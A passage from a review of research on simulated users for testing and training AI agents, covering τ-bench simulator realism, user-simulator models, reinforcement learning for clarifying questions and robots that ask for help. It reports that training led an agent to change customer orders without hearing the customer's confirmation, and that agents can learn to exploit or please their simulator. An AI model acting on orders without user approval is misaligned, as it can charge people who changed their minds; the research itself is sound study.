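They also tested how much the choice of simulator matters, using the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The range of nearly 9 points is about as large as the average gain Wu and colleagues measured from adding a user. The three lowest results are too close to rank with confidence, since each is an average of three runs with standard deviations of up to 3.3 points. Sonnet 4.5 may have done well partly because it had seen τ-bench's tasks in training.

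To compare simulators with people, the researchers first ran the agent five times on each task with GPT-4o as the customer. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with GPT-4o, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with American participants. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded in 39.0%. Averaged over all six levels, simulated and human results differed by 15.1 percentage points. The researchers conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look harder than they are and moderately difficult tasks look easier.

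The researchers chose the hardest tasks because the agent had failed them, so the conclusion about those tasks is weaker than it looks. An agent that normally solves a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. If the researchers had rerun the 0% tasks with the same simulator, the agent would probably have solved some of them, narrowing the gap. This problem affects the extremes most, so the shortfall on the 60% tasks is harder to dismiss, although it comes from only three tasks.

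The agent's success rate also varied among people. Among Americans aged 55 and over, it succeeded in 52.1% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The second figure comes from only 22 people, but the difference between the dialects remained statistically significant across all ages after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. In the other countries, success ranged from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India, but the differences were not significant.

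The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched by difficulty, and decided who was at fault:

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who relied on failures with simulated customers would spend more time fixing the agent's own mistakes and less on helping it handle confused or incomplete instructions. The simulated customers still caused 40% of the failures, so agents lose points for mistakes they didn't make.

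The human figure may be too high for ordinary customers. Participants had to learn a stranger's order from a paragraph and remember every condition in it, such as exchanging the thermostat alone if no suitable keyboard was available. Someone dealing with their own order already knows what they want. The same problem affects Zhou and colleagues' study, where the 63.6% success rate comes from people playing assigned roles.

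### Do simulators always flatter the agent?

Both studies found that simulated customers are much more polite than people. Seshadri and colleagues found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated messages and 19.9% of human ones. Both studies found that the agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. They differ on message length. Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as too wordy, while Seshadri and colleagues found similar lengths (13.4 words per message for simulated customers and about 12.5 for Americans).

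Findings also differ on whether simulated users make an agent look more successful than it is with real people. In Zhou and colleagues' study, most general-purpose simulators raised the agent's success rate, by up to 14 points. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the effect depended on the task and on who the people were. The agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50.0%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success. That is almost the same as its success rate with speakers of Standard American English, but well above its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Depending on whom they recruited, a developer could conclude that the simulator is accurate or that it overstates success by more than 10 points.

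The absolute success rates in the two studies aren't comparable, because one used GPT-5.2 as the agent on every task and the other used GPT-4o on tasks balanced by difficulty. Still, a developer can't correct for the use of simulated users by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

### Telling the simulator to act more human

The cheapest repair is to change the simulator's instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared it with the standard version on 50 tasks:

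| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Human-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Gap in agent success (percentage points) | n/a | 18 | 29 |
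| User-Sim Index | n/a | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the model less polite and led it to hold back more information, as intended, but the model also expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion, so it became less realistic overall. The researchers tried only one prompt on one model, and they don't rule out better results from other prompts.

Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite expressions no more than once or twice in a conversation. This brought its results 4 to 6 points closer to those of Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but moved them 2.4 points further from those of speakers of Standard American English and slightly further from those of Nigerians. Giving the simulated customer a name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, improved the match for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6.

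Prompts about personality can also produce caricature. τ-bench's original instructions include lines such as "You are extremely distraught", and Zhu, Tan and colleagues found in *RealUserSim* (2026) that different models interpret them very differently. Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. When the researchers removed such lines, the agent's average success on retail tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, and it rose with all six simulators. On airline tasks it hardly changed. The researchers conclude that scores from different simulators aren't comparable when the instructions contain these lines.

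They instead copied the habits of particular people. They took more than 14,000 real conversations with chatbots and had GPT-4o write a profile of each user as a set of commands, with examples from the user's own messages. One command was to repeat words for emphasis, with the example "the most the most famous food". GPT-4o then played each user with and without the profile, and a GPT-4o judge decided whether each simulated conversation matched the real one on five aspects of behaviour. The profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Most of the original 24.2% came from technical knowledge, which matched 93.3% of the time without a profile. The other four aspects rose from between 6% and 8% to between 26% and 39%.

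When simulated customers used these profiles in τ-bench, the agent's success rate fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The changes for individual simulators ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to realistic communication, but some failures look more like simulator errors. One simulated customer with a terse profile, which was supposed to cancel two reservations, told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. The simulator's prompt gave style priority over everything else, and a real customer wouldn't risk two extra cancellations just to keep a message short. Without human results for the same agent, there is no way to tell whether the lower success rate is closer to the rate with real customers.

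### Training a model to be the user

Language models trained as assistants learn to be helpful, clear and cooperative, which may make them bad at playing users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model called UserLM to write the human side of a conversation. They started with Llama 3 8B before its assistant training and trained it on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarized what each person wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to write the person's first message from this summary, to write later messages from the summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the person had stopped.

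UserLM behaved more like a person than GPT-4o did on several tests. It scored 63.5 on F1, where 100 is perfect, at predicting when a conversation would end, while GPT-4o scored 1.4. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stopped playing the user and tried to answer 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM.

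The researchers then had both models bring 65 mathematics and programming problems to an assistant running on GPT-4o. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM. They consider the lower score more realistic, but they don't report how the assistant performed with people on these problems. UserLM communicated about 76% of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and added new demands in 43.8% of cases, such as forbidding certain built-in functions. Real people do these things too, but it is unknown how often they would with these problems.

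Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a lower agent score is not necessarily a more realistic one. On τ-bench, the agent did worse with all four specially trained simulators than with people, which they attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of the four, UserLM, had an index of 62.0 and sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It learned from brief summaries of what people wanted, which may have prepared it poorly for a task with exact order details and fallback conditions. Another trained model, HumanLM-opinion, came last of the 31 simulators with 46.9.

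A simulator that imitates its training conversations well may still fail when the agent behaves differently. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a way to test this with online clothes shopping. Google researchers collected more than 4,000 conversations in which paid participants shopped with an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant, without telling them, to either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and had a degraded search tool. Participants then reported how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each point.

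The researchers compared three simulators: one with only a prompt, one that also received similar human conversations as examples, and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model trained on the human conversations. To test adaptation, they gave the simulators data only from conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. The simulator with only a prompt remained polite and patient. The two that had human data became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had done.

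This is a demanding test for a simulated user, because an agent under development will often behave in ways nobody has recorded. The human data did not make the simulators fully convincing, as a model trained to tell human from simulated conversations identified nearly all the simulated ones. The researchers had also warned participants that the assistant was a prototype and might perform badly, so ordinary shoppers might have been less patient with it.

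### Matching the range of users

Simulated users may each seem realistic but be too alike as a group. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem. For coding and for writing, the researchers took 5,000 real WildChat conversations and had each of 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how the user behaved in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users' behavior fell into each.

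This comparison shows which behaviours simulated users lack and which they show too often. For example, they might never paste in an error message without comment, though 5% of real users do, and many might begin with a numbered list of requirements, though few real users do. Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of error into one number, which is 0 when real and simulated users have the same distribution of behaviours.

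Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulators were much further from real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing, and GPT-5.4 was close behind. UserLM came closest for writing, at 0.411, but its training data overlaps with the test conversations. Part of the gap may come from the assistant, because the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5.

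These rankings conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results. HumanLM-opinion, which came last on τ-bench, nearly matched the best simulator on coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on coding but had one of the lower indexes on τ-bench. The studies measure realism differently, and their tasks also differ. Someone asking a chatbot for code can phrase the request freely, while a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed script. Evidence that a simulator is realistic in one setting therefore doesn't show that it is realistic in another.

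Mehri and colleagues also found that a mixture of two simulators with complementary habits resembled real users more closely than either simulator alone. Benchmark designers usually rely on one model to play every user, so mixing simulators could be an easy improvement. The mixture would still leave out any behaviour that neither simulator produces.

### Can simulators still rank agents?

Zhou and colleagues still suggest using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Inflated scores do little harm in a comparison if the simulator inflates every agent's score by about the same amount.

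Neither τ-bench study tests whether simulators rank agents as people would, because each had people interact with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues did repeat part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same, but this doesn't answer that question.

Some direct evidence comes from other tasks. In BIRD-INTERACT, systems' success rates with human experts correlated strongly with their rates under the two-step simulator, and less strongly with their rates under the ordinary one. SimulatorArena, a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues, covers 18 assistants for mathematics and writing. Zhou and colleagues report that it found simulators matched human evaluations better when they had a profile of the user, but they also cite it as evidence that profiles alone are unreliable. These results support using simulators to find large differences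 between agents, at least when somebody has checked the simulator against people on the same kind of task.

Inflation matters more in comparisons between a human-gated system and an autonomous one, because only the human-gated system talks to the simulator. Suppose an autonomous agent completed 60% of τ-bench tasks when it received the whole request at the start. Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest that a version that talked to people would score about 4 points higher, and one that talked to the most generous simulator would score about 18 points higher.

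## What do models learn from practising questions on simulated users?

Faults in a simulated user distort a score when researchers use it only for testing, but if they use it for training, those faults can shape how the agent responds to all its later users. Developers take this risk because ordinary training does little to encourage language models to ask questions.

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant by showing it good replies to requests, then rewarding the kinds of replies that raters prefer. Both steps tend to judge one reply at a time, but a question such as "What's your budget?" only helps after the user has answered it. A finished booking looks helpful immediately, and the rater may never learn that the ticket cost $200 too much. Questions are even less useful to an agent that practises alone on complete instructions, because nobody is there to answer them.

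The untrained models in recent experiments behave accordingly. In experiments by M R and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, rarely asked anything when it could decide for itself. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained another open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Early in training, its written reasoning wrongly stated that a conversation contained all the necessary information.

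### One round of practice

Practice uses the set-up of a clarification benchmark, with details such as the cabin and budget known only to the simulated user. Once the agent has finished the task, a program or a second language model scores the result. In the simplest version, the reward is the score minus a penalty for each question:

reward = outcome − penalty × number of questions

The agent attempts the same request several times, and the training algorithm compares the attempts. Here are four of them, with a penalty of 0.1 and results invented for illustration:

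| Attempt | Questions | Booking | Reward | Difference from the average (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | wrong | 0 | −0.3 |
| B | cabin, budget | correct | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| C | cabin, budget, and three about meals | correct | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| D | budget | wrong cabin | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The algorithm makes everything the agent wrote in B and C slightly more likely, and everything it wrote in A and D slightly less likely. After many rounds, the agent asks about cabins and budgets more often. This procedure is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the recent studies use. Many versions also divide the differences by the spread of the rewards.

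If the penalty were 0.5 per question, B would earn nothing, the same as a wrong guess. GRPO gives every part of a conversation the same credit, so in attempt C it rewards the three pointless questions about meals along with the correct booking.

Researchers often leave out the penalty for asking questions. M R and colleagues instead fixed the number of questions during training. Acikgoz and colleagues did not penalize questions, and they warn that their agent could learn to ask too many.

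### Origins in 2024

M R and colleagues describe two earlier papers, from 2024, that applied simulated conversations to clarifying questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri and colleagues simulated conversations and selected those that made the agent more likely to produce an oracle's response. A conversation that brought out the right details would therefore score well.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated several users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question. For example, one person who asks when a country last won the World Cup may mean the men's tournament and another the women's. They ranked clarifying questions by how well the users' answers helped the model work out what each user meant. Their method covers only one clarifying question, whereas the later studies let the agent ask several and learn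 from the whole conversation.

### Scoring the question or the outcome

SpeakRL rewarded the agent for its questions, regardless of the task's outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 25,000 practice dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar bookings, and planted ambiguities in them. The agent earned up to one point for separating its private reasoning from its question to the user in the required format. The rest of the reward depended on Claude Sonnet 4's judgement of whether the question was relevant, clear, specific, connected to the conversation and useful for the task. CLARITI also rewarded the questions themselves, but its score included whether the user could answer them.

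Acikgoz and colleagues then measured how many booking tasks the agent completed with a simulated user:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to imitate the practice dialogues | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on pairs of good and bad dialogues | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
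| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.3 |

Imitating the practice dialogues barely helped, although they were full of clarifying questions. Each pair in the third row matched a successful dialogue with a failed one that had the same goal but no questions. Training on these pairs worked as well as reinforcement learning, within the margin of error. The model apparently needed evidence that not asking leads to failure, which both methods provided.

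The results are weak evidence of how the agent would do with other users, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dialogues, judged the questions and played the user in the test. Training and testing also used the same part of MultiWOZ, a collection of booking conversations. The agent may have learned to ask good questions, or only the kind that Claude Sonnet 4 approves of and answers well.

M R and colleagues reward the outcome. Their assistant writes a description for an image generator, and the simulated user, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, has the full description of a photograph. The reward is the share of details missing from the request that appear in the assistant's final description, so recovering six of ten earns 0.6. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and each is credited relative to their average. Guessing earns little credit because a detail that the assistant can guess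 will turn up in most attempts and raise the average.

On 78 new requests, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when it asked one question per detail, and the trained assistant recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions and left its guesses about as good as before.

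Some of this improvement came from longer questions. The trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained assistant's. Fixing the number of questions doesn't limit their length, so an assistant can do better by asking for more in each one. When the trained assistants could choose when to stop, they usually stopped too early, asking fewer questions than there were hidden details, and their average recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

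### Trying the trained assistant on people

M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping when they wanted the result. Everyone did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
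|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between the written and reference descriptions | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity between the generated image and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant produced better matches in less time, with fewer but longer exchanges. It had learned entirely from a simulated user, so this is direct evidence that practice on simulators can help an assistant work with people. The researchers didn't ask participants about effort, so they don't claim that the work felt easier.

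The trained assistant's advantage was much smaller with people than with simulated users. Across the researchers' similarity measures, it was between 0.014 and 0.034 with people and between 0.040 and 0.195 in simulation. The comparison is rough because the two analyses adjust for the number of questions differently. The difference is still unsurprising, since participants could look at the photograph as they wrote, and half of their opening requests were at least 74 words long. The simulated requests had up to 15 details deliberately removed, which left more for the assistant to find out by asking questions.

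The experiment also didn't test whether the assistant knew when to ask, because the assistant kept asking until the participant stopped. M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, whereas their impatient simulated users stopped regardless of how much they had conveyed. Practising on impatient users brought no clear advantage, even in tests with such users. In simulated tests with one question per hidden detail, an assistant trained on impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details from impatient users, and one trained on patient users recovered 69.1%.

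An earlier training framework, UserRL, also included a test with people, but only five took part. M R and colleagues think its simplified protocol could leak the hidden information.

### Learning to skip the confirmation

Making the simulated user harder to deal with doesn't necessarily prepare an agent for difficult users. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All* with a program that replaced 20% or 40% of a simulated customer's sentences with a marker showing that they were inaudible, as on a bad phone line. An agent might hear that the customer wants to return a water bottle for a refund, but miss the order number. The simulated customer didn't know what the agent had missed.

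The researchers trained agents on clear and on partly inaudible customers, then tested each agent on both. They used retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, the larger of their two agents:

| Customers in training | τ²-bench, clear customer | τ²-bench, 40% inaudible | ToolWOZ, clear customer | ToolWOZ, 40% inaudible |
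|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% inaudible | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% inaudible | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Agents trained on inaudible customers did not serve such customers better than the agent trained on clear customers by more than the variation between training runs. On τ²-bench, they also served clear customers worse than that agent did.

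The timing of questions apparently matters more than their number. When Bao and colleagues told agents on ToolWOZ that replies might be incomplete, the agents asked five times as often after an inaudible sentence, but their success rate hardly changed. The researchers then took 150 conversations at a point where part of the customer's reply was missing and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the missing words raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer to repeat them once recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every inaudible sentence recovered 12%. When the researchers kept only the 105 cases in which a necessary detail really was missing, the share recovered by asking once fell to 25%.

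Training also made the agent more likely to change an order without hearing the customer's confirmation, a fault that the success rates don't reflect. On τ²-bench, an agent should ask for confirmation before changing an order. Bao and colleagues found that when the customer's "yes" was inaudible, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and made the change anyway 18% of the time. After training on customers who replied clearly, it made the change 78% of the time.

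They attribute this to the reward, which checks only the final state of the shop's database. If the simulated customer wants the exchange anyway, an agent that waits for the "yes" gets no more reward than one that doesn't. Acting without the "yes" is harmless in such a task, but in real use the agent could charge someone who had changed their mind. Training on simulated users can therefore weaken an approval step that depends on the agent's behaviour. If the software itself required approval, it would still block the action until the user agreed.

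Bao and colleagues improved results with inaudible customers by changing how the agent receives credit. Before each action, their agent writes a private note of what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The training algorithm then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. Suppose that in several attempts the agent knows the area and party size for a restaurant booking but not the day. If it asks for the day and the attempt succeeds, that turn gains credit. If it books without the day and the attempt fails, that turn loses credit.

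On ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences inaudible, this method raised the success rate from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger agent and from 72.0% to 76.8% for the smaller one. The larger agent reached 80.8% when trained only on clear customers, so most of its gain came from better use of the practice conversations, though this is based on single training runs. All of these tests used the same simulated customer, gpt-oss-120b.

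### Learning the simulator instead of the user

An agent can earn a high reward by exploiting quirks of its simulator, such as a tendency to agree or to phrase requests neatly. Researchers call this overfitting, and it is easy to miss when they train and test the agent on the same simulator.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. They describe this approach as the most common and list *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) as an example. Another simulator, built like UserLM, was the same language model trained on the human side of real WildChat conversations. The researchers rewarded each assistant with scores from two language models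 that judged its replies.

They then tested the assistants with simulators they had and hadn't met in training. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| User in the test | Original assistant | Trained on the role-playing simulator | Trained on the human-data simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Human-data simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Simulator built from other real conversations, new to both | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

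The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator. With the other simulators, the assistant trained on the role-player scores almost 10 points lower than the other assistant. In a related comparison, the gap grew as the conversation went on, probably because the less predictable follow-up messages moved the conversation further from what the assistant had practised.

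Suh and colleagues also asked 283 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained on the role-player to the original in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained on the human-data simulator in 58.1% of comparisons with the original and in 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained on the role-player.

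Together, the two sets of results suggest that testing on simulators alone can overstate an assistant's improvement. The assistant trained on the role-player gained about 12 points with simulators it had not trained with, but people saw no improvement. The judges may be part of the reason, because the two language models that set the training reward also scored the simulator tests.

On WildBench, a benchmark built from real chat requests, a larger simulator produced a significantly better assistant when it was trained on human data, but not when it was a role-playing model. Giving the role-player a real person's opening message and a personality closed part of the gap on that benchmark. The researchers didn't test the resulting assistants on people, so the 50.6% figure applies only to the simplest kind of role-player.

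The difference in tasks probably explains much of why M R and colleagues' assistant improved with people after practising on a role-player, while this one did not. Their simulated user only had to state facts about a picture, and the reward depended on whether those facts reached the final description. In open-ended writing, a useful reply depends on how the person reacts to the previous one, which is harder to simulate. Consistent with this explanation, Suh and colleagues' two trained assistants differed most on creative writing and role-play, and did not differ significantly on mathematics and coding, where there is usually a correct answer. A simple simulator may be enough for practising clarifying questions about a missing budget or order number.

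Changing the simulator can also make little difference. In a small exploratory experiment, Bao and colleagues trained agents on customers simulated by gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, then swapped the simulators. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this pattern had disappeared. The differences were within the noise, and two models from the same family may behave similarly.

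### Training a more human simulator first

If a simulator's habits carry over into the agent, one remedy is to improve the simulator before using it. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from real conversations. Many of these had no record of why a user wrote a message, so they added ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which users report their reasons for each message and their reactions to the assistant's replies. The simulator learned to write a private thought before each message, using these reports as examples.

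They also found 13 recurring habits in the ThoughtTrace data, including keeping a criterion secret, adding demands along the way and refusing to cooperate with clarifying questions. In simulated customer-service conversations, the simulator earned a reward for showing an assigned habit naturally, at a sensible moment and without contradicting the facts of the case. It lost points for announcing the habit.

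Reward training can also damage a simulator. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, found that ordinary GRPO made a simulated person worse at keeping secrets in social role-play. A simulator trained this way would leak the hidden details when a model practises asking it questions. The paper's simulator, Ditto, kept secrets better when it also learned from written criticism of its behaviour.

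Phan and colleagues then froze MIMESIS and used it to train agents on interactive tasks. They used eight kinds of task, keeping three for testing. They also trained a comparison agent with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. When nine other simulators played the user, the agents trained with MIMESIS had a higher average score with each one, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Their overall average was 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

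It rose further, to 31.1, when the agent also learned from the simulator's private thoughts. After each reply, a coaching model read the simulator's thought and next message and wrote a short note on how the agent could have done better. The algorithm compared how likely the agent's words were with and without the note, and reinforced those that the note made more likely. The agent did not see these notes when it was in use. Because the notes are based on a model's imitation of a user's thoughts, they can teach the agent no more about people than the simulator has learned.

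The evidence for MIMESIS as a stand-in for people is weaker than the consistent gains suggest. Phan and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, acting as the agent on τ-bench, succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer and 63.6% of the time when people did. Like Zhou and colleagues, they conclude that commercial models make the tasks too easy as customers, and they find that purpose-built simulators come closer to the rate with people. But Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6%, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap would reflect a better agent, and a simulator that matched 63.6% would make the tasks harder than people do.

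Their comparison of trained agents uses simulated users throughout. Some of these simulators aren't fully independent, since Ditto and MIMESIS both trained on tasks from the same collection, but the gains also appear with commercial models such as GPT-5.6. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) lets the simulator supply the reward as well as the conversation. Assistants trained this way did better on WildBench than those scored by a separate judge, and the training needed less computation. But this method removes an independent check, because the simulator directly rewards an assistant that has learned to please it.

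## What do robotics experiments assume about the human helper?

The simulated users described so far mostly supply facts, such as a budget or an error message. The helper in a robotics experiment may also choose the robot's next move or do part of its job. In most of these experiments, the robot estimates its uncertainty before each decision. If the estimate passes a threshold, the robot stops and asks, and the helper supplies the right action or answer. Raising the threshold saves the helper's time, but the robot fails more often.

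Researchers have focused mostly on estimating uncertainty, and have usually assumed that the helper is always available and right. This is a strong assumption because the robot hands over the decisions that are hard for it, and many of them may be hard for a person too.

### Ask4Help: an expert takes the controls

*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) used simulated robots that had already learned household tasks, such as finding a named object in an unfamiliar home. It left each robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) unchanged and trained a second policy to decide at each step whether the robot or an expert should act. Expert help reduced the reward, so the second policy learned to use it sparingly. The simulated expert was a program that planned from the simulator's record of the home.

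When a programmed expert took 13% of the steps, the robot's success rate at finding objects rose from 52% to 86%. On a harder task, restoring a rearranged room, it rose from 7% to 90.4%, with the expert taking 39% of the steps. The robot rarely succeeded at this task alone, so the second result mostly reflects the expert's ability. A person steering by the robot's camera would know less than the program and might sometimes take a wrong turn. Singh and colleagues also ran trials with people and reported that the method worked in practice.

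In later work, the human helper often answers a question instead of taking control of the robot. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated household robot an ambiguous request for an object and trained it to ask which one the user meant. The robot still relies on the helper's answer.

### KnowNo: a guarantee that depends on the answer

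*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that guarantees a minimum success rate. For example, a user might ask a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability, and KnowNo removes the unlikely ones. The robot carries out the remaining option, or asks a person to choose if there are several.

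The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to decide which options to keep. Suppose the researchers want a success rate of at least 85% and have 99 solved example tasks. For each task, they calculate one minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. They then take the 85th smallest result, because 85% of 100 (the number of examples plus one) is 85. If that value is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.48 and the metal one 0.45, the robot keeps both and asks for help.

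The correct option is guaranteed to be on the list in at least 85% of new tasks, on average over possible sets of examples, provided the new tasks are statistically similar to the examples. Ren and colleagues extend the guarantee to plans with several steps by calibrating on whole plans. To make the guarantee cover task success, they also assume that the person picks the correct option whenever it is on the list and that the robot can carry it out.

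If the person instead picks wrongly 5% of the time, independently on each question, the guaranteed success rate becomes:

guaranteed success = 0.85 × 0.95^(number of questions in the task)

| Questions in the task | Helper always right | Helper wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 85% | 81% |
| 3 | 85% | 73% |
| 5 | 85% | 66% |

If errors depend on whether the list contains the correct option, the guarantee for one question falls slightly further, to 80%. An unanswered question has the same effect as a wrong answer if the robot stops and leaves the task unfinished.

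A stricter target doesn't solve this. At a 95% target, the robot keeps more options and asks more often, so the person has more chances to make a mistake. With one question per task, the guarantee would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The 5% human error rate may also be too low if it comes from easy questions, because KnowNo asks only when the model finds at least two options plausible.

In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac gave the language model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguous requests. Combined with conformal prediction, this kept the statistical guarantee while reducing unnecessary questions. Fewer questions mean fewer chances for a person to answer wrongly, but the guarantee still depends on the person choosing correctly.

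### Spending a limited number of expert calls

Another approach is to ask where the outcome is least predictable. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, call their method HULA. It uses the return, R, which is the total reward the robot collects from a given point onward, with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning often estimates the expected return, E[R]. HULA also estimates the expected square of the return and uses both to calculate the variance:

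Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])²

Suppose a robot beside a trap is equally likely to reach the goal, for a return of 1, or fall in, for a return of −1. Its expected return is 0 and the variance is 1. If the chance of success is 95%, the expected return is 0.9 and the variance is 0.19. HULA calls the expert when the variance reaches a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would ask for help in the first case but not the second.

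The robot learns both estimates from its own attempts, updating them after each batch of attempts. If r is the immediate reward, γ the discount on later rewards and R′ the return from the next position, then R = r + γR′, and squaring both sides gives:

E[R²] = r² + 2γr × E[R′] + γ² × E[R′²]

The published equation omits r from the middle term. The robot needs no expert during training, because it can estimate everything on the right-hand side from experience.

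Singi and colleagues compared HULA, which trains without calling the expert, with agents that could call the expert during training and were penalized for each call. Each of these agents made about 70,000 calls. At ten seconds per call, a person would need about 194 hours to help train one agent.

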